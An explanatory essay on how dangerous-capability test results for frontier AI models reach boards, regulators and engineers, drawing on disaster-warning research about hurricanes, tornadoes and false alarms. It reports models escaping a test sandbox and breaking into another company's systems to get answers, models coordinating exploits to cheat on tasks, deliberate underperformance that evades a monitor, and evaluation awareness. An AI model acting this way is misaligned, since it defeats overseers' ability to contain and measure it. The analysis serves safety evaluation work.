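# Communicating dangerous-capability evaluation results to boards, regulators and engineers

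## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation find, and who has to act on it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and often during training, and they invite outside organisations to run more. Most of the tests concern biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and the automation of AI research. The practice was voluntary at first. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine of those policies set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

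*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. How much the capability weakens that constraint depends on who is using the model. A chemist with a laboratory and a novice with a laptop lack different things, and a chatbot can't supply either of them with enriched uranium. A test measures only what the model does, so people have to judge whether that would remove a real obstacle for a particular user.

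### From a score to a decision

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 and published most of the steps that led to the release. One of the biology tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They cover the points where someone making a biological weapon would need tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the laboratory bench and rarely write down.

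Astra scored 63.33%, the equivalent of 38 questions. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests in this field, and Astra refused many of the questions. When the evaluators counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions. The pass mark, which comes from the consensus answers of human experts, is 80%, so whether Astra reaches it depends on how one treats the 16 questions it did not fully answer. OpenAI counted them as correct to get a cautious upper bound.

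A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. Multiple-choice answers don't measure this, so OpenAI links the two by assuming that laboratory know-how is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. It ran three further tests of that know-how. Astra beat the expert-based mark on two and missed it on the third, scoring 45.37% against 54% even after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion.

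Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry account of current practice, classes this kind of reasoning as a bottleneck assessment. A threat simulation gives stronger evidence. Novices attempt a long sequence of the real steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare how far they get. The two methods can give different results. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not settle how much Astra would help a novice.

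A threshold judgement concerns what the model could do without its protections, so judging risk also requires assessing those protections. In Astra's case they include trained refusals, automated filters and account bans. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that a safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Whether that is good enough depends on how attackers would use the model. OpenAI reasons that a person building a weapon would need tailored help repeatedly, so one answer slipping through matters less. Test scores can't settle how much remaining risk is acceptable. The company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation informed by an internal report on the safeguards, and leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

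Astra's cybersecurity results had larger consequences. The top threshold, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this level out, and it disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Testing was still going on, but OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI's assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The company had delayed parts of the release, judged its strengthened safeguards sufficient, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

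The evidence behind that judgement was mixed. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser after 29 hours, but the build turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings are relevant to the word "hardened" in the threshold, and OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give each.

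Other developers face the same gap. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Two releases from November show the step from capability to risk most clearly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are one underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In April, Anthropic had kept the earlier Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large jump in ability.

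### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't draw it out. Testers try to draw out abilities by giving the model better instructions, more time, extra training or software tools, which is called elicitation. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do, because more elicitation might reveal more ability. In the browser test, the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day.

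Eliciting a model's best performance is expensive, which makes it hard to do across large test sets. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run, costing about $1,000, in which an AI agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's store. Repeating such a run hundreds of times would be impractical. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure average performance on a small budget, and an agent stopped by a login puzzle or a usage limit scores zero, just like one that could never have done the task. Early warning depends on the best performance, because what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common.

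A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, and it concluded that the low rates it found were not substantial evidence in either direction. In a capability test, the concern is that a model will deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed, not that it is inclined to, but it also means that OpenAI would probably miss such behaviour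 if it arose unprompted, as the company acknowledges.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models can recognise when they are being evaluated. The size of this effect is unclear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct the results for it.

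Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training inflated the score, which makes the score weak evidence of ability. It then built a new set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's results on that set showed that the ability was real. It again did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

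### When models pass everything

Evaluators call a test saturated when models pass almost all of it. Before that point, a developer can use the test to rule out a dangerous capability in a model by comparing its score with another model's. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 5 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research partly because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. If one model scores 97% on a saturated test and the next scores 99%, the difference does not show whether the newer model can do something harder and more harmful, because the test contains nothing harder.

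Tests now saturate very quickly. OpenAI retired the two cyber tests it had used for its High threshold because they were saturated. A replacement, on taking apart software without its source code, first appeared in the Astra system card, and the model already scores 99.2% on it when given four attempts. The 60 tacit-knowledge questions and another biology test that Astra passed may also be saturated, which leaves only one of the three passes behind the High judgement free of that doubt. When Anthropic tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals on automated influence campaigns, the model scored in the range associated with a threshold, but that test also appeared to be saturated.

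New tests again leave room for models to score higher, but their pass marks are less certain. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for three new biology tests of its Critical level, using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting them was difficult. Astra fell short of all three.

### Boards, regulators and engineers

The people who receive these results can do different things about them. The table shows the usual pattern, though it varies by company and legal system.

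| | Board | Regulator | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can order | A delayed release, money for safeguards, an outside review | Disclosure, more testing or correction, within its legal powers | A stopped run, a closed network route, a new filter, retraining |
| Must act within | Days or weeks, before a launch | Days after an incident; months or years for a rule | Minutes to days |
| Knows | The business and its obligations; seldom the tests | The law and what several developers report; little about any one model | The model and the test set-up; less about attackers and the law |
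| Accountable for | The company's conduct | Public safety and the lawful use of its powers | A fix that works |
| Costliest mistake | Approving a release on a result it misread | Fixing a poor rule in place too early, or waiting until harm is done | Removing the symptom and leaving the cause |

The regulator's entry has two halves because AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Kapoor and colleagues value early demonstrations mainly for the extra time they give institutions, which adapt more slowly than models improve.

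The engineers' mistake has a recent precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, there had been a warning weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt the channel they had used to coordinate, and they later used it in the break-in. Whether to keep training models that behaved this way was a decision for people with more authority than the engineers.

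### Who writes to whom

Evaluation results are reported in several kinds of document, which differ in who sends them, who reads them and when. Testers send an internal finding to colleagues who can act on it, often before the tests are complete, and it may never leave the company. OpenAI's conclusion of 6 August about Astra was an internal finding, but unusually it became public the next day. A developer publishes a system card, normally on release day, with test results and a description of the safeguards. The developer can revise the card later, as OpenAI did three times in September with Astra's. A risk report comes out periodically and assesses the danger from a developer's models together with their safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, also covers unreleased models. An incident notice follows an event, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and goes to the people affected,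 the authorities or the public, sometimes because the law requires it.

Few directors or officials will read a whole system card, and shorter versions leave things out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses Astra's card into seven points. One is that in simulated coding work, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That point omits the fact that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of those runs, against 2.8% for the older model. The full card includes these figures, along with the finding that the improvement held up when the evaluators excluded such runs. The omission did not make the claim false, but someone who read only the summary could not have known there was a doubt to check.

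One reader may ignore an accurate result that another reads too much into. A director who saw OpenAI's previous model rated "High" in biology may pass over the same rating for Astra, although the tests behind it are now much less able to show whether anything has changed. An official who sees Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may conclude that it can break into any browser. An engineer who knows about the leaked flaws may dismiss that score, along with the warning that Astra can find new flaws.

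## What makes people act on a warning?

Disaster researchers have spent decades studying why people respond differently to the same warning. Their work describes in detail how people go from hearing about a danger to acting on it. Most of the evidence comes from households facing hurricanes, floods and similar hazards, so it may not hold for a board or a government agency.

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes the steps that typically lead people to take a protective action, which is what a warning asks them to do, such as evacuate. It draws on research into floods, eruptions, hurricanes, earthquakes, and chemical and nuclear emergencies.

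### From a warning to a decision

People first learn of a hazard when they see or hear it themselves, such as a funnel cloud, when they notice others reacting, such as neighbours packing their cars, or when someone sends them a warning. Some hazards, including radiation and some toxic chemicals, can't be seen, heard or smelled. Dangerous abilities in AI systems are usually like this, so the people who must act on them depend almost entirely on what the testers tell them.

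Before people can weigh a warning, they have to receive it, pay attention to it and understand the words, and any of these steps can fail. When a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, the warnings on English-language radio did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Lindell and Perry also point out that terms such as "Saffir-Simpson category" (for hurricanes) and "millirem" (for radiation) mean nothing to many of the people at risk. Sutton and Reynolds (2025) similarly argue that nobody should have to guess what a "Tsunami Advisory" is, as in the alerts that reached phones in California, Alaska and Hawaii in July 2025. A director who reads that a model is "High" in biology, with no definition, also has to guess what the term means.

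People who understand a warning form beliefs about the threat, the possible actions and the other people involved. Their beliefs about the threat mostly concern personal effects, such as injury, damage to their home or disruption to their work. They judge an action by how well it would work and how much money, time, skill and cooperation it would take. They judge other people, including officials, scientists and employers, by their expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility for providing protection. Early research on earthquakes attributed residents' low preparation to their belief that the federal government was most responsible for protecting them.

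With these beliefs in place, people work through five questions.

| Step | Question | What a coastal resident might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The hurricane is coming here |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | My street could flood |
| Search for actions | What could I do? | Leave, or move upstairs |
| Assessment of actions | Which option is best? | Drive to my sister's house inland |
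| Implementation | Do I have to do it now? | Leave tonight, before the roads fill up |

Anyone who can't answer a question with a clear yes or no tends to look for more information, and moves on once they have settled the doubt. A warning that doesn't answer some of the questions leaves readers more to find out. Lindell and Perry warn that this searching can go on until it is too late to act. Even people who have decided to leave may be unable to, because they have no car or safe route, or because a family member is elsewhere.

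Few people go through every step in order. A very credible or powerful source can get immediate compliance without an explanation. Trust may also change how people use other information. Xu, Liu and Liang (2026), in *Decoding cooperation-oriented protective behavior amid public health crisis*, surveyed 1,417 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Among those with more trust in authoritative sources, perceived risk was less closely linked to the sources they used. One explanation is that people who trust the authorities pay less attention to anyone else, although a single survey can't establish that. A board that trusts its safety team might similarly act quickly on a warning but be slow to notice when the team has missed something.

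Lindell and Perry describe some parts of the model as well supported, others as having conflicting evidence and others as largely untested. For example, the model implies that experience of a hazard makes people see more risk, which makes them take precautions. The few studies that tested such chains found that the middle step explained only part of the effect. The five questions are therefore more useful as a list of what people need to know than as a fixed sequence.

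### Milling

People often delay acting on a warning while they check it. They phone relatives, turn on the news, watch what the neighbours are doing and pass the warning on. Researchers call this milling. Mileti and Peek (2000), writing about warnings of nuclear power plant accidents, describe people forming a "definition of the situation" before they act. People base this definition on the event, their past experience and how those around them behave, and they revise it as they learn more.

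Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, is not a sign of panic, which Lindell and Perry say is rare in disasters. They attribute poor responses more often to inadequate information than to faulty reasoning. Milling can make people more likely to comply in the end, but it takes time. People do more of it when they think they have time to spare, sometimes wrongly. Hurricane evacuees who wait until the last minute often forget that bad weather and traffic will slow them down.

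Checking is also useful when the warning is a test result. OpenAI's experts, for example, noticed that the browser Astra had broken into was missing protections. But it is hard to know how much time to allow. Lindell and Perry found no research on how long people take to prepare mentally for protective action, so their model can explain a delay but can't predict its length.

### What a warning should contain

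A warning can shorten the search by answering people's questions in advance. *What it Takes to Get Passed On* (Sutton, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) summarises research by Dennis Mileti, John Sorensen, Jeannette Sutton, Michele Wood and others on what a warning needs to include. According to this research, an effective warning identifies its source, the hazard and the likely effect on the people at risk. It also includes the time of issue, what people should do to protect themselves and the time by which they must have done it. The wording should be specific and unambiguous, and it should agree with other warnings about the same event.

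People also need to know whether the danger applies where they are. *USF researchers turn to the public to improve hurricane evacuation messaging* (Matson, 2025) reports on a survey of Florida residents after hurricanes Helene and Milton. People were more likely to leave when the information was clear, specific to their area and direct about the expected impact.

When a warning leaves something out, people have to ask. According to Sutton and Reynolds, someone who received the July 2025 tsunami alerts might well have wondered what to do, where to go and how long it would last. Instructions can also be incomplete. Lindell and Perry note that notices about contaminated water often tell people to boil their drinking water without saying whether to boil water for ice, brushing teeth or washing dishes.

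Evidence that these contents change behaviour is harder to find. Sutton and colleagues studied 698 messages from 31 official Twitter accounts during the five days of the Boston Marathon bombing and manhunt in 2013. They found that content, style and sender all contributed to how often the public retweeted a message, and that no single feature dominated. In their earlier study of a wildfire, messages that described the impact or gave instructions got substantially more retweets. Retweeting is observed behaviour, which makes it better evidence than a survey answer, but someone can share a warning without doing anything to protect themselves.

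Bradley, McFarland and Clarke (2014) screened 5,224 articles for *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication* and found 27 studies that met their criteria. Only two were randomised trials, one assigning individuals and the other groups. One of the largest effects came from flood-prone villages in Iran, where residents formed disaster teams, drew up plans and practised evacuating over three months. Their odds of having taken various precautions rose 6- to 50-fold, while the odds in villages without the programme changed by a factor of 0.4 to 2.7. But the villages were not randomly assigned, and some of the precautions, such as holding an evacuation drill, were part of the programme itself. The review also excluded studies of communication between disaster professionals, so it can't show whether the same methods work on people whose job is to respond.

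### Who leaves before a hurricane

Hurricanes provide the largest body of evidence on what people do after a warning. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricanes with 11 studies that asked people what they would do in a hypothetical one. Official warnings consistently predicted evacuation. So did living in a mobile home or a high-risk area, seeing the storm or other people's reactions to it, and expecting severe personal consequences. Age, income and other demographic factors mattered less.

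*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) includes an earlier version of this analysis, covering 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of imaginary ones. The figures below are its average correlations with the decision to leave, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Predictor | Real hurricanes | Imaginary hurricanes |
|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 0.36 | 0.15 |
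| Seeing friends or neighbours leave | 0.32 | No estimate |
| Living in a high-risk area | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Expected wind damage | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Strength of the storm | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Age | −0.01 | 0.00 |

A hurricane's strength is closely related to whether people say they would leave an imaginary storm, but barely related to whether they leave a real one. Official warnings are more than twice as strongly correlated with leaving in real hurricanes as in imaginary ones. The correlation for the strength of imaginary storms is a rough estimate from only two studies, and part of the correlation for official warnings may reflect the danger itself, because officials tend to warn the people who are most exposed. Still, the differences are a reason to be careful with surveys that ask what people would do. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in real and imaginary hurricanes for 10 of the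 17 variables they could compare, so such surveys are informative about some influences and misleading about others.

Huang also analysed questionnaires that households returned after Katrina and Rita. Official warnings had a direct effect on whether people left, in addition to any effect they had by changing how much damage people expected. This fits Lindell and Perry's point that some people comply because an authority tells them to, without working through the reasons.

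When the psychologist Roxane Cohen Silver and her colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 Floridians about Hurricane Irma, their initial analysis found that a person's own perception of the risk was the strongest predictor of evacuating. They surveyed the same people in the 60 hours before landfall and again four to six weeks later. People asked only after a storm may remember their earlier judgement of the risk in a way that fits what they did, and surveying them beforehand as well avoids some of this. *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, a review of the research, describes such designs as relatively uncommon. Some people's view of their risk did not match the emergency agencies' view of which areas were most dangerous, so an accurate official assessment won't necessarily reach the people it concerns.

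### Describing the impact, and using fear

Weather agencies have tried to correct such misjudgements by changing what their warnings describe. An impact-based warning describes the weather's likely effects on homes and neighbourhoods as well as the wind speed or rainfall. Britain's Met Office introduced such a service in 2011, and the US National Weather Service has been moving towards one. Some warnings also use strong, personal language about the threat to the lives of people who stay.

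*Is storm surge scary?* (Morss, Cuite and colleagues, 2018) tested these approaches on 1,716 people living in coastal areas that Hurricane Sandy had affected. Everyone read about an imaginary hurricane due in two days, but three parts of the text varied at random. The hazard description mentioned wind alone, wind and flooding, wind and storm surge, or wind and storm surge with an explanation of the term. The impact description was mild or severe, and the language about the threat to life was neutral or frightening.

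The severe-impact and frightening texts both increased people's stated intention to evacuate, but the effects were small. Mentioning storm surge, which causes more deaths than any other part of a US hurricane, made no difference. Having evacuated for Sandy predicted intentions better than any wording did. The stronger wording had no larger effect on people who lived in high-risk areas, so it did not help to direct the warning at the people who most needed to leave. This matters because the cars of people who leave unnecessarily can block the roads for those who need to go.

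*Understanding Public Hurricane Evacuation Decisions and Responses to Forecast and Warning Messages* reports an earlier experiment in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in which strong language had a drawback. Residents saw a forecast cone, a map of where the centre of a storm may go, with different combinations of text. One text, which Demuth, Morss and colleagues reproduce, described the coming storm surge as "extremely violent, destructive, and deadly". People who read it had stronger intentions to evacuate than people who did not, but they also rated the information as more overblown and its source as less reliable. A text about the height of the surge also strengthened intentions to evacuate, and the summary of the results mentions no such drawback for it.

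Combining messages had unexpected effects. Some residents also read that the hurricane's eye had a 55% chance of coming ashore in their county, which weakened the other texts' effect on their intentions. A statement about how well evacuation works made people less likely to think the information was overblown.

The Extended Parallel Process Model, a theory from psychology, would explain the last result. Under this theory, people who feel threatened also consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they doubt either, they may deal with the fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Everyone in the 2018 experiment read that evacuation was effective and got instructions for it. The experiment therefore can't show how frightening language affects people who have no good option, who under the theory are the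 most likely to deal with the fear instead of the danger.

The effect of fear may also depend on how dangerous people already think the storm is. *Fear Language in a Warning Is Beneficial to Risk Perception* reports an experiment in which frightening advice had the most effect when a hurricane was weakening. People may need more persuading when a storm seems to be fading but could still kill them. In all these experiments the storms were imaginary, and no participant faced the trouble or expense of evacuating.

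### Differences between hazards

A finding about hurricanes may not carry over to other dangers. *Warning Messages in Crisis Communication* (Rahn, Tomczyk and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 403 people in Germany saw a real warning about a thunderstorm, an attack in a city centre or COVID-19, then said how likely they were to follow its advice. For the thunderstorm, people who expected more serious consequences intended more strongly to comply, as did women and older people. For the attack, the best predictor was how anxious, tense or sad people expected to feel, and for COVID-19 it was age.

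These factors explained 27% of the variation in intentions for the thunderstorm, 9% for the attack and only 5% for COVID-19. The COVID-19 figure is low partly because nearly everyone who read that warning intended to follow it, with an average of 4.49 out of 5, which left little variation to explain. These readers were slightly less worried about being affected after the warning than before it, so people can evidently intend to act without becoming more afraid. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the participants were volunteers with an average age of 29 and the researchers recruited the COVID-19 group separately in March 2020.

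During the same pandemic, South Korean authorities sent tens of thousands of emergency alerts to mobile phones in 2020. Yeon, Kwak and Chung (2022), in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea*, sorted the alerts into "warnings", which reported local cases and the places those patients had visited, and "guidance", such as advice to wear a mask. They compared the number of alerts each week with how much people moved around, as measured by mobile phone data.

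Yeon and colleagues found that people moved around less in weeks with more warnings in four of the five cities they examined. Guidance had no significant relationship with movement in any of them. A more detailed analysis of one city, Ulsan, over 45 weeks showed the same pattern, with a standardised coefficient of −0.405 for warnings and a non-significant 0.175 for guidance. The researchers conclude that telling people about a risk close to them works better than repeating the same advice.

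The study supports giving local, specific information about a threat, but it is weak evidence against including instructions. Much of the guidance was about masks and handwashing, which people can follow while going out as often as before, so movement data would miss its effect. By the later months most people already knew the advice, whereas with a new danger nobody has told them what to do. Officials also sent more warnings when cases rose, so people may have stayed at home because of the cases rather than the warnings.

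### A test result with no action, owner or deadline

Suppose a test team reports that a new AI system can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and nothing more. Lindell and Perry's model predicts that readers who accept the finding will look for the information the report leaves out. An engineer may already know which network connection to close, but a director probably doesn't and will ask for a briefing, another test or news of what other companies are doing. Some of this checking is worthwhile, since the result could be wrong, but it takes time during which someone could have restricted access to the system.

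If the report names no owner, each reader can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. The security team may expect the board to decide, while the board waits for a recommendation. Similarly, in studies of households, people who see protection as their own responsibility tend to prepare more for earthquakes and tornadoes, though this evidence is correlational.

People can easily put off an action that has no deadline, even if everyone supports it. Lindell and Perry give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of a damaging earthquake at 67% within 30 years. A family has no reason to bolt down the water heater this week rather than next, and people tend to wait until the earthquake comes. A planned launch gives a board a date to work towards, but staff may be using the system internally long before then.

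More alarming language would not provide any of this. It might make directors more concerned, but the Miami results suggest it could also make them see the testers as less reliable. Unlike households, directors have legal duties, expert staff and the power to give orders, so they may find the missing answers faster.

A developer can also settle many of these questions before the test. Lindell and Perry say that a specific evacuation plan needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport. The equivalent for a capability threshold is a policy that states which safeguard applies, who puts it in place and how soon. If the policy only commits the developer to considering further measures, the board still has to work out what those measures are after the result arrives, perhaps a few days before launch.

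## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Forecasters worry that after many false alarms, people will ignore a real warning. They call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This share is called the false-alarm ratio.

Forecasters can lower the false-alarm ratio by waiting for stronger evidence before they warn, but they miss more tornadoes as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes US forecasters making this trade. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, and researchers disagree about that.

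### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn tested whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings in a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000.

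A computer program advised most of the students. It recommended salting the roads once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. In the table, a compliance score of 1 means students made the recommended choice no more often than students who received no advice.

| Advised salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
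|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students who saw the most false alarms trusted the program least and followed its advice less than the two middle groups. But the group with the fewest false alarms also followed its advice less, perhaps because the program had missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Among students who received advice alone, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality.

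Giving the probability of freezing alongside the advice worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. But even the group with the fewest false alarms saw them more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source that is nearly always right.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, ran a similar game over 100 rounds. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid the risk of losing 100, which made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. When it was, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, and those who saw only a recommendation paid 62% of the time. False alarms made both groups less willing to depart from their usual choice, but the effect was larger for players who saw only recommendations. The researchers think this is because a bare recommendation sounds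 certain, so people lose more confidence in it when the loss doesn't happen.

### Tornado warnings

Outside the laboratory, the most worrying evidence is that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. It estimated that, with other factors held constant, a local false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. The study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the model did not include.

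In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done in response to one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. Each interview took place within about a month of the event. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The coefficients imply that the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

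However, the interviewees had little idea of the false-alarm ratio. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's beliefs about false alarms, nor did those beliefs predict their actions. False alarms may shape people's habits without anyone counting them, or something else about these counties may explain the result. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and the researchers urge caution.

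In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Beliefs about accuracy partly reflected the local record of warnings and tornadoes. However, the survey measured intentions, and the hurricane studies showed how far intentions can differ from behaviour.

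*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports the opposite pattern in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each percentage-point increase in the ratio they perceived. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings respond more often and also notice more false alarms.

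The region also makes a cry-wolf effect hard to detect, because most of its counties had very high false-alarm ratios. The average was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about how people respond when warnings are usually right.

### Two evacuations in one season

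In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for the two storms, but both came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents a study that Dow and Susan Cutter began less than two weeks after Fran, with face-to-face interviews of 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach.

The share of residents who evacuated rose from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran, even though the first evacuation had proved unnecessary. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect, but it is evidence against a large one. About three quarters of the residents made the same choice both times. When asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would stay, but only a few of them blamed false alarms. Most said their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both storms.

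Government officials may still have lost credibility. Dow reports a significant loss, and residents named the media, especially the Weather Channel, as their most reliable source. The interviews took place after both storms, so they can't show how much credibility the officials had before. But people can go on evacuating while relying less on the authorities who order them to.

### Why the results differ

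Students in the salting experiment learned the outcome of every warning immediately, 60 times in a row. Residents seldom get such clear feedback. As Trainor and colleagues point out, the National Weather Service has no system for telling people that a warning was a false alarm, or why. People have to judge from what they see, so a tornado that misses their street may look like a false alarm even if it hits the next town.

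People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. The official ratio counts both kinds equally, but people may forgive the first more easily.

Explaining why an alarm was false may therefore make people less likely to ignore later warnings. South Carolina's residents could watch on television as the hurricanes turned north, so they knew why the storms had missed them, which may be why the first evacuation had so little effect on the second. However, none of these studies compared explained false alarms with unexplained ones.

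Responses can also weaken among people who still believe the warnings. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 alerts about military attacks. People sought shelter quickly at first, but their response faded over time even though the danger was obviously real. The review *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) cites many reports of compliance falling after repeated evacuations and notes that evacuating is itself exhausting.

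The evidence supports a modest cry-wolf effect, which is probably larger when people are told what to do without a reason and never learn why nothing happened. None of these studies tested boards or regulators. A board receives few warnings and can ask for an explanation of each one, which should reduce the effect, but its members may remember a single expensive false alarm for years.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

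A decision can be right even though the danger never arrives. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the loss has a probability *p* of happening without it. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, which averages *p* × *L*. On average, the precaution pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

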